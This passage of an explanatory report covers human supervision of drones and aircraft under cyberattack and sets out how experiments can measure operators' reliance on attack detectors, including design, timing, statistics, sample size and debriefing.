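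The drone can't see what the attacker is doing, so its plan must not depend on this. The software therefore has the drone choose several moves first, then works out how the attacker could have altered each one. If the operator then checks the position successfully, the system corrects it and the game restarts from there. If the check fails, the drone carries on or the operator tries again.

Suppose a drone is due to fly three squares north. The attacker can push it up to three squares east or west, so it could end up in any of seven squares. The direct route crosses streets that all look alike, and in the worst of the seven squares the operator has a 60% chance of judging the position correctly. A slightly longer route follows a coastline, where that chance is at least 90% in every square. The planner would accept the detour if it was short enough and kept the drone away from hazards.

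Waiting longer makes this harder. After six moves north, the drone could be in any of 13 squares, so it is more likely that at least one of them resembles the place on the map. But frequent checks take up the operator's time, so the planner also limits the number of checks.

Elfar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated mission over a 10-by-10 grid. The later the first check came, the lower the chance of a correct check that the planner could guarantee. A check after six moves was a good compromise because it required a relatively short detour. If workload limited the operator to four or fewer checks, the planner could not guarantee any chance of reaching the target against the worst possible attack.

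Planning was also slow. Building the model took about six minutes for a check after six moves and about an hour and a half for a check after eight. These times might be acceptable before take-off, but not when new hazards appear during the flight.

No operator followed the schedule while supervising a drone under attack. The evidence from people comes from the image comparisons described earlier, in which only participants who had enough time favoured the places reached by the planner's safer route. The guarantees also depend on the model's assumptions that no attack occurs during the first stage of the flight and that repeated checks are independent. If they are independent, two checks that each have an 80% chance of success give a 96% chance that at least one succeeds. But if the operator fails because two neighbourhoods look alike, a second look at the same place will probably fail too.

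The planner is designed for the worst attacker and doesn't account for how rare attacks are. When attacks are rare and the detector catches most of them, few checks made without an alert are worth the time. Scheduled checks therefore make the most sense when operators have reason to expect an attack, or when the drone has no detector that could catch one.

### Chimes for long, quiet missions

An operator who stops watching during a quiet mission won't notice an attack that sets off no alert. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tried to prevent such lapses in attention with chimes that reminded people to look at the screen. The number of chimes rose and fell in a regular cycle. The idea came from a participant in an earlier study who was distracted 45% of the time but performed almost as well as the best participant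 by switching attention in cycles.

Nine students each supervised four simulated vehicles for two four-hour sessions, one with chimes and one without. They could read, eat, talk or use their phones. Required mission tasks took only 2.1% of their time, and no session included a cyberattack.

The chimes did not significantly change performance, and average scores were slightly lower with them. The students were distracted only 12% of the time, compared with 44% in the earlier study, so most had little need for a reminder. Some found the chimes confusing because they were already watching the screen. The students were also competing for a $250 gift card while being recorded on camera, which may have kept them more alert than operators on an ordinary shift.

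The most distracted student ignored the screen 31% of the time in the session with chimes, but he paid more attention when there were more chimes. He scored above the group average with chimes and below it without them. His own score was nevertheless lower with chimes, perhaps because that was his first session. His correlation between chimes and attention was the only one of nine to reach significance. Nine tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one significant result about 37% of the time even if the chimes had no effect.

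Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggest that chimes might work better if they depended on what the operator was doing. A reminder given only after a long period without checks would avoid interrupting someone already paying attention. It would still need to specify what to check, because a spoofed drone can look normal on the map.

### Cyber training for airline crews

Training should help operators recognise an attack and choose a response even when there is no alert. *Détermination du Besoin de Formation à la Cybersécurité pour les Pilotes* (Eymoz, Geslain and colleagues, 2023) tested this with eight two-pilot crews. French and Israeli aviation authorities, Israel's cyber directorate and ASL Airlines France ran the experiment.

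The crews flew a simulated Boeing 737 from Lyon to Bergamo without knowing that the study was about cyberattacks. Before the flight, all of them received a self-study module on the rudder system, which disguised the study's purpose. The trained group also received a self-study module on cyber threats to aircraft. Each flight included five attacks.

| Attack | What the crew saw or heard | Result |
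|---|---|---|
| False altitude broadcast | The controller saw them at 28,500 feet, but their altimeters showed 29,000 | Crews checked and asked questions, but the evidence was inconclusive |
| False weight message | A text message gave a weight 4.8 tonnes too low | Responses varied |
| False fuel reading | Fuel appeared to increase by 200 kg a minute | No clear diagnosis or adequate response |
| GPS spoofing | The position drifted by about 100 metres a minute until warnings appeared | All crews responded correctly |
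| False terrain alarm | "Pull up" sounded with the runway in sight | All crews responded correctly |

No crew realised that it was facing a series of attacks. One trained crew mentioned cybersecurity once during the flight, and nobody in the debriefings suggested an attack as a cause. The training made no clear difference to how crews handled the problems, although none of them put the flight in danger.

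The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. If each group had four crews, even three successes among trained crews and none among the others would not have been statistically significant. The result also applies only to a short module that pilots studied alone. Eymoz and colleagues suggest classroom or simulator training instead, which would cost airlines more.

After experiencing five simulated attacks in the experiment, 12 of the 16 pilots answered a survey. Two-thirds said they were now more aware of how cyberattacks affect flight safety, and over 90% said they were more aware of the need to report possible attacks. Their answers don't show that they would handle another attack better.

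The experiment also can't show whether training leads crews to suspect attacks that aren't there. Every flight contained attacks, and Eymoz and colleagues didn't measure false suspicion. They warn that training could lead crews to blame a cyberattack for an ambiguous fault, especially since real attacks are rare.

Crews coped best when they had both an alarm and a procedure, whether or not they understood the cause. A new procedure might therefore help more than general cyber training. In a procedure for the false fuel reading, pilots could add the fuel burned to the fuel remaining and compare the total with the amount loaded. If the figures didn't match, the pilots would know not to count on the extra fuel, without having to decide whether the cause was an attack or a broken gauge.

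## How can an experiment measure the effect of an alert and of its absence?

An operator who overlooks a spoofed drone while the detector is silent may have trusted the detector or may be bad at spotting spoofed drones. The ground-vehicle experiment probably couldn't separate these explanations, because every officer seems to have had a Sentinel. To separate them, an experiment needs an extra group without a detector, and it needs to take care over what all participants expect.

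### Adding a group with no detector

For the operator with four drones, researchers can start by varying whether an attack occurs and whether an alert appears, which gives true alerts, missing alerts, false alerts and correct silence. Suppose 90% of participants rescue a spoofed drone when they get an alert, and 50% do when the detector misses the attack. The 40-point gap combines the help the alert gives with any drop in checking among people who expect an alert and don't get one. Researchers can separate these effects by comparing both groups with a third that faces the same attack without a detector.

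| Participants who rescue the drone | If silence does harm | If silence does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Detector sends an alert | 90% | 90% |
| No detector | 70% | 50% |
| Detector stays silent | 50% | 50% |

In the first case, the alert adds 20 points and waiting for an alert that never comes subtracts 20. In the second, the alert adds 40 points and its absence has no effect. An experiment without the condition in the middle row would find the same 40-point difference in both cases.

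We can also use these numbers to work out whether the detector is worth having. If it catches a share *H* of attacks, people who have it rescue 0.9*H* + 0.5(1 − *H*) of the attacked drones. In the first case, this is more than the 70% that people rescue without a detector whenever *H* is above one half. A detector can therefore help people rescue more drones overall, even if it makes them worse at noticing the attacks it misses.

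In *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, Skitka found this pattern with ordinary events instead of attacks. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and pressed a button at each waypoint on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong advice on another six.

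Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided group still scored higher over the whole session, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid helped with the 88 events on which it was right.

The unaided students had also spent the whole session finding events for themselves, so some of their advantage may have come from practice and some from knowing that no alert would come. Researchers can separate the two effects by letting two groups work with the same detector for most of the session, then telling one group that it is off for the remaining flights. The groups then have the same experience with the detector, but only one still expects alerts. That group should get a routine message confirming that the detector is on when the other group is told it is off, since any message might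 prompt people to check the camera.

A control group that never has a detector shows what would happen if an organisation didn't install one. A control group whose detector goes off late in the session shows how much the expectation of an alert matters at that moment.

Researchers also need normal flights in every group. Otherwise, someone who recalled every drone would look like an excellent detector of attacks.

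### Setting what participants expect

If half of the flights without an alert contain attacks, the absence of an alert doesn't help a participant judge whether there is an attack, and a participant who realizes this will ignore it. But at a realistic base rate of 1%, a participant might fly for days without encountering an attack. A workable compromise is a session of 60 short flights, 20 of them with an attack. The detector catches 19 of the 20 attacks and gives false alerts on 2 of the 40 normal flights, the same 95% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate as in the earlier examples.

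| | Attack | No attack | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 19 | 2 | 90% |
| Silence | 1 | 38 | 2.6% |

Participants now have some reason to trust the absence of an alert. But 90% of alerts are true, compared with 16% for the same detector at a 1% base rate, so participants would have little reason to tire of false alerts. Studying the cry-wolf effect would require another group that receives many more false alerts. When attacks are rare, the absence of an alert is trustworthy and alerts are not, and one session can't reproduce both conditions.

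At two minutes a flight, the session would last two hours. Wohleber et al. note that supervising several drones differs from a standard vigilance task because the operator keeps switching between subtasks, so findings about people who watch a single display may not apply. The missing alert should come at a random point near the end, matched across groups. If it always came last, the effects of tiredness could be mistaken for misplaced trust.

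The briefing affects expectations too. All groups need the same account of what attacks look like and how common they are. If only the detector groups heard about spoofing, the comparison would also measure the effect of that information. All participants with a detector should hear the same figures for its accuracy, though they may not believe them. The students in Skitka's study knew that their aid could fail and guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Researchers should ask participants for such an estimate at the end of the session, because asking earlier could start them thinking about missed attacks.

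False alerts and missing alerts also differ in how easily people notice them. Jackson and colleagues made the two errors equally noticeable for 68 people who supervised simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid. Trust fell by a similar amount with both kinds of faulty aid. As Meyer predicted, compliance was still higher with the miss-prone aid, while reliance was higher with the aid that gave false alarms. People can therefore respond differently to the two errors even when both are equally noticeable and reduce trust by a similar amount.

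### Why only the first missing alert is a surprise

A participant who discovers one missed attack has a new reason to check for attacks when there is no alert. Suppose the detector has caught all 18 attacks so far. A simple way to estimate its miss rate is to add one imaginary catch and one imaginary miss to the record, which gives 1/20, or 5%. After one real miss, the estimate nearly doubles to 2/21, or 9.5%. With a shorter run of successes, the first miss would raise the estimate by more percentage points.

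Participants' responses to later missing alerts are also no longer comparable. Participants who caught the first attack without an alert know that the detector can fail, while those who overlooked it may trust the detector as much as before, unless someone tells them about the attack. The participants therefore form groups with different expectations, and the researchers didn't choose who went into each group.

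*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* describes an experiment that avoids this problem. Participants ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that was perfect for several trials and then unexpectedly failed once, giving one group no advice and another group wrong advice. A control group never had an aid. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did.

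An experiment that tests only one surprise yields only one response from each participant. Repeated failures give steadier estimates for each person, but *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, a driving-simulator study, warns that repeating only a few kinds of failure gives participants practice at handling them. The same is likely in experiments that put several attacks into one flight, where a crew that has just caught one attack may be looking for the next. The earlier study of six attack variants that Smith and colleagues describe is one such experiment.

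The simplest solution is to make the first missing alert the main test and plan the rest of the session around it. Researchers can add more missing alerts afterwards and report the responses to them separately as evidence of how people adapt.

### Timing a response, including one that never comes

Researchers can time the response to a true alert from the start of the attack or from the alert. Suppose an alert comes 15 seconds into an attack and the participant responds 8 seconds later, while a participant without an alert responds 20 seconds into the attack. The alerted participant is faster if timed from the alert (8 seconds) but slower if timed from the start of the attack (23 seconds), and the spoofed drone flies for 3 seconds longer before the response.

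Response time measured from the start of the attack allows a fair comparison between people who receive an alert, people whose detector stays silent and people who have no detector. Response time measured from the alert shows how long people take to interpret and act on it. It is also the only measure available for a false alert, since there is no attack to measure from. When an attack causes a slow drift, researchers should also record when the camera and map first differ enough for a careful observer to notice, because people can't respond to that evidence before it appears.

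Some participants will not respond before the flight ends. If researchers leave them out, the average response time covers only the people who noticed the attack, and a detector that falsely reassures most people, causing them to miss the attack, could appear to have no effect on speed. Recording the end of the flight as these participants' response time is also wrong, because they might have responded much later or not at all.

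Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, handles unanswered attacks by treating their times as "censored", meaning we know only that the person had not responded by that time. Suppose six participants each have up to 120 seconds to respond to an attack. Three respond, after 20, 40 and 60 seconds. A software failure ends a fourth participant's flight at 50 seconds, and the other two reach 120 seconds without responding.

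| Time from attack | Still observed, with no response yet | Responses | Estimated share yet to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 40 s | 5 | 1 | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 60 s | 3 | 1 | 67% × 2/3 = 44% |

This is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. At each response, it multiplies the previous share by the proportion of people still under observation who did not respond at that moment. The participant with the software failure counts at 20 and 40 seconds and then drops out. The estimated median response time is 60 seconds, when the share first falls below half. Averaging only the three people who responded would have given 40 seconds.

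A log-rank test can compare these curves between groups. A Cox model also estimates how many times as likely one group is to respond as the other at any given moment, among people who haven't responded yet. The usual Cox model assumes that this ratio stays constant over time. An alert may break that assumption by prompting many responses in the first few seconds and few after that. If so, comparing the share of people who have responded by, say, 30 and 60 seconds is clearer.

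The method also assumes that whatever ended the observation was unrelated to how soon the person would have responded. This holds when software fails at random, but not when a drone crashes because its operator overlooked the attack, so researchers should count such a crash as a failed response.

An experimental condition can also affect whether people act without affecting how quickly they do. In *Human Perceptions of Reliability of Autonomous Drone Systems Under Dynamic Disturbances*, people watched an autonomous drone and could order an emergency landing. Stronger disturbances changed whether they intervened but did not notably change their reaction times, so measuring reaction time alone would have missed the effect.

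### Did silence make people less observant or more cautious?

If participants rescue fewer flights when there is no alert, they may be looking less carefully, or they may see the same evidence but need more of it before acting. Their *d′* and criterion can help separate these explanations. In the following example, no participant receives an alert, and an intervention counts as a hit if the flight is attacked and as a false alarm if it is normal.

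| | Intervened during attack | Intervened on normal flight | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 70% | 15% | 1.56 | 0.26 |
| Silent detector, possible result A | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Silent detector, possible result B | 50% | 15% | 1.04 | 0.52 |

The 50% alone does not distinguish result A from result B. In result A, people tell attacks from normal flights as well as the unaided group does, but they need stronger evidence before they intervene. That may be a reasonable response to a detector that is usually right. In result B, they are worse than the unaided group at telling the two apart, perhaps because they have stopped checking the camera.

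If each participant gets only one missing alert, researchers can calculate *d′* for a group but not for each person. A hit rate of 0% or 100% would also make *d′* infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of trials each is out of, so 10 hits out of 10 become 10.5 out of 11.

Camera checks provide much more data on each participant than attacks do, because attacks are rare. The software can log every time a participant opens a camera view while no alert is showing, long before anything goes wrong. If participants with a detector checked less often than those without one, that would be direct evidence that they rely on it. An eye tracker can show whether they spend less time looking at the picture, though someone can look at the wrong hillside without realising it is wrong. After an attack begins, the same records show what the participant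 searched, in what order, and whether they found the evidence before acting.

### Scoring the response

Researchers should write the rule for scoring operators' responses before the first session. If a drone's GPS is spoofed, an operator might score 2 for switching to a working navigation source, 1 for landing safely, and 0 for recalling the drone on the false GPS signal. On a normal flight, the operator might score 2 for carrying on and 0 for recalling the drone needlessly. Experts can agree on the scores for each scenario, taking into account battery level and distance from home. The scores can then be applied by someone who doesn't know which group a participant was in.

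An experiment should score accuracy separately from response time. If a fast wrong answer and a slow right one receive the same combined score, nobody can tell whether the alert changed speed or accuracy. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, also recommends measuring the human and machine as a team, using quantitative, objective measures that are relevant to the mission. In the search for injured soldiers, such a measure might be how much ground the operator and drones covered before the batteries ran down, or how many casualties they found.

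Researchers need a separate rule for counting a decision as over-reliance, because an operator who carries on during an attack that triggers no alert may have correctly judged that the evidence was too weak to justify a recall. The researchers have to specify what the participant could have seen and why that should have been enough to prompt one.

### Workload, trust and suspicion

Participants have to report some things themselves, and the timing of the questions can warn them that the automation is about to fail. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, paused a simulated air traffic control task every three minutes so that 204 students could rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. The automation failed to deal with 6 of 30 conflicts between aircraft. Only a fifth of the pauses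 came before one of these failures, so students couldn't treat the questions as a warning.

Students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts after reporting a higher workload than was usual for them, and more after reporting higher trust than usual. In the team's earlier experiment, however, a rise in trust had preceded slower responses. A high trust rating therefore doesn't reliably identify someone who has stopped checking.

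According to a presentation published by the National Academies, trust is an attitude, dependence is a behaviour, and the correlation between them is often low. Researchers measuring reliance should therefore count checks. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, measured trust and reliance separately when people reviewed past drone intrusions with an AI system. A satisfaction survey alone would have favoured the conversational interface, which improved perceived usability, but people who used it showed less appropriate self-reliance than people who used a dashboard.

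Suspicion is harder to measure during the task, because asking whether someone might be acting maliciously suggests the idea to the participant. Researchers can reduce this risk by waiting until the critical flight is over and starting with an open question about what was happening. They can then ask separately about uncertainty, possible malice and mental effort, the three parts of suspicion in Bobko's theory. However, participants may adjust their ratings once they know how the flight ended.

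### When to use a mixed-effects model

If each participant supplies one response to one missing alert, researchers can compare two percentages with an ordinary test. Once people respond several times, their responses are no longer independent, because a careful operator tends to do well throughout. A hard scenario also lowers everyone's score. A mixed-effects model allows for both:

log odds of a correct response = baseline + effect of condition + person + scenario

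The "person" term accounts for some people performing better than others, and the "scenario" term accounts for some attacks being harder. If an alert affects some people more than others, the model also needs a term that lets the alert's effect vary by person.

Suppose 32 people each respond eight times, and any two responses from the same person have a correlation of 0.2. The 256 responses then estimate the overall success rate about as precisely as 256/(1 + 7 × 0.2), or about 107, independent responses would. Comparing conditions within the same person can instead increase precision, because each participant acts as their own control. But a statistical model can't make up for too few scenarios. If every missing alert involves one of the same two attacks, testing hundreds more people will only make the estimates for those two attacks more precise.

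Researchers can also model a person's usual level of trust separately from changes in it, as Griffiths and colleagues did by comparing each of a student's ratings with that student's average. The same method could show whether the Air Force officers slowed down when they became more suspicious or the more suspicious officers were slower in general.

### The University of Virginia drone plan

In 2018, Kim and colleagues planned a drone experiment whose 12 scenarios varied ten factors at once, each with two levels. The factors were attack, alert, number of drones, battery level, mission location, distance from home, density of targets, mission progress, a report on past attacks and a damage assessment.

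Testing every combination of ten two-level factors would take 1,024 scenarios. Kim and colleagues used a Plackett–Burman design, which took only 12. In this design, each factor is at each level in half the scenarios, and every combination of levels for any two factors appears equally often. All 12 scenarios therefore contribute to the estimate of every factor's effect. The design is good for screening, or finding which of many factors have large effects, as long as each factor's effect doesn't depend much on the levels of the others.

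Each combination of attack and alert appears in three scenarios. The effect of an alert should depend on whether there is an attack, which statisticians call an interaction. This interaction is measured by comparing the six scenarios in which the Sentinel is right (true alerts and correct silence) with the six in which it is wrong (missing and false alerts). However, the plan's scenario table shows that these two sets also differ in other ways.

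| Number of scenarios with | Sentinel right (6) | Sentinel wrong (6) |
|---|---|---|
| One drone instead of two | 4 | 2 |
| Open terrain instead of shielded | 4 | 2 |
| High battery instead of low | 4 | 2 |

The correlation can be calculated by giving each scenario two labels. The first is +1 if the Sentinel is right and −1 if it is wrong, and the second is +1 for one drone and −1 for two. The labels match in eight scenarios and differ in four, so the correlation is (8 − 4)/12, or 1/3. The correlation is also 1/3 for location and for battery level. The interaction has a correlation of 1/3 or −1/3 with each of the eight factors other than attack and alert.

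The bias could be large. Suppose the Sentinel's mistakes don't affect pilots' scores, but one drone, open terrain and a full battery each raise the average score by 12 points. Each of these conditions occurs in two-thirds of the scenarios where the Sentinel is right and in one-third of those where it is wrong, so each adds 4 points to the gap in average scores between the two groups. The three conditions alone would therefore make pilots score 12 points higher on average when the Sentinel is right.

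Statistical adjustment offers only limited help. A model with a baseline, ten factors and this interaction would have 12 quantities to estimate from 12 scenarios, leaving none to check whether the model was wrong. Because the eight other factors account for eight-ninths of the variation in the interaction, the standard error of its estimate would be three times as large as in a design where the interaction was independent of them.

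Two of the factors also depend on the alert. The Sentinel reports past attacks and identifies damaged subsystems when it detects something, so it would send neither message in the six scenarios without an alert. Yet the table assigns both factors a level in all 12 scenarios.

Adding 12 mirror-image scenarios, with every factor switched to its other level, would remove the correlations with the eight factors. An attack with an alert would become a normal flight without one, so the Sentinel would still be correct, but one drone would become two and a full battery would become a low one. The imbalances in the two sets would then cancel. Interactions between other pairs of factors could still distort the result, so if the experiment studied only alerts, it would be simpler to hold most of the mission factors constant.

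Kim and colleagues called this a first phase for screening factors and planned a second experiment, so the design's poor estimate of this interaction is unsurprising. The plan also includes a Sentinel in every scenario, so even perfect estimates couldn't have shown whether pilots were less likely to notice an attack when the Sentinel gave no alert than when they had no Sentinel.

### What the 2020 report found

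In an October 2020 technical report, Kim and colleagues describe an experiment with pilots recruited at the Air Force Institute of Technology. The pilots learned about cyberattacks, recovery options, the Sentinel and the controls before flying simulated surveillance missions. After each scenario, they completed an online survey about the response they had chosen, how they had weighed the quality of a recovery against the time it took, and how confident they were.

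The report's summary states the hypothesis that a pilot and Sentinel together choose better solutions than either a pilot without a Sentinel or an automatic system without a pilot. The first comparison is close to the one missing from the 2018 plan. But the summary doesn't include the number of pilots, success rates or response times, so it provides no evidence for or against the hypothesis. The surveys it describes also pose a practical problem, because explaining their reasoning after every scenario could make pilots think more carefully in the next one, including about whether to believe the Sentinel.

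### How many participants are enough?

Gontar and colleagues' attacked pilots made the correct decision in 7 of 10 flights with a warning and 4 of 10 without. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a real difference of that size, 70% against 40%, exists between two separate groups. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *p̄* is their average, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

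*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With *p̄* = 0.55, the calculation is:

*n* = (1.96 × 0.704 + 0.84 × 0.671)² / 0.30² ≈ 42

The experiment therefore needs about 42 people in each group, or 84 in total. An exact test, which is more conservative with small samples, would need nearly 50 in each. With 12 people per group, the chance of detecting the difference would be about 30%, so a null result would be very weak evidence that there is no difference.

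A third group raises the total to 126. The researcher might make two main comparisons, such as alert against no detector and silence against no detector, and test each at the 2.5% level to limit false discoveries. Each group would then need about 51 people if both differences are that large.

Smaller effects require far more participants. Distinguishing 70% from 60% takes about 356 people per group. Interactions also require large samples, because they compare one difference with another. Detecting a 30-point gap between two differences takes roughly four times as many people in total as detecting a single 30-point difference. This is another reason to choose one main comparison in advance instead of measuring ten factors and looking for any that stand out.

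### Realism

Nobody dies in a simulator, so participants need another reason to care about the outcome. Griffiths and colleagues paid a bonus of 5 to 20 Australian dollars for good performance. Researchers running a drone experiment could deduct more from such a bonus for a lost drone than for a needless recall, and tell participants the ratio. If the two mistakes cost the same, participants will reasonably miss more attacks than the military would accept.

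The operator should also have other tasks, such as planning routes and finding casualties, because complacency appears mainly when something competes for the operator's attention. The attack should look as it would on a real mission. In GPS spoofing, for example, the map should still look normal while the camera view looks wrong. Kim and colleagues warn in the 2020 report that a gap between simulated and real missions may be unavoidable, and that uncontrolled differences in immersion, interactivity and complexity could invalidate the findings.

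### Deception and debriefing

Researchers can't warn participants that the next alert will fail to appear, but they don't need to lie about the detector. In the 60-flight session, they can truthfully say that it catches about 19 of every 20 attacks, without saying when it will miss one. Claiming that it catches every attack would make the missing alert more surprising, but the claim would be false, and a participant who overlooked the attack would have been following the researchers' instructions.

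Participants can agree beforehand to learn some details only at the end of the experiment. At that point, researchers should first ask what each person noticed and whether they guessed the study's purpose. Researchers should then reveal which alerts were false, which attack had no alert, and that this failure was deliberate. Participants should also be able to withdraw their data.

Debriefing matters more for people who use similar equipment at work. A pilot who has just seen a simulated detector miss an attack might distrust a real detector without good reason, and one who has repeatedly switched off false alarms might keep switching off alarms in a real aircraft. In a small squadron, researchers also have to ask participants not to describe the missing alert to colleagues who haven't taken part yet, because one conversation could remove the surprise for everyone else.

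### Trained operators or students?

A university can realistically recruit 126 participants, but that would be a large share of the pilots at many units. Students can stand in for professionals on some questions. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. If a silent detector makes students check the camera less, professionals could well do the same.

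Students don't know the procedures, the aircraft or the consequences of abandoning a mission, so their performance and recovery choices are a poor guide to those of trained crews. Background can affect performance even on a simplified interface. Stutts found that non-gamers did worse on one than aviators and gamers.

Researchers could sensibly test students first to find out whether the missing alert has an effect and how large it is, then run the same main comparison with trained operators. A small professional sample can show whether the scenarios are believable and the scoring rule makes sense, but it can't confirm that professionals are immune to the effect. Even if 10 pilots all catch an attack that triggers no alert, the 95% confidence interval for their true miss rate runs from 0% to about 31%.
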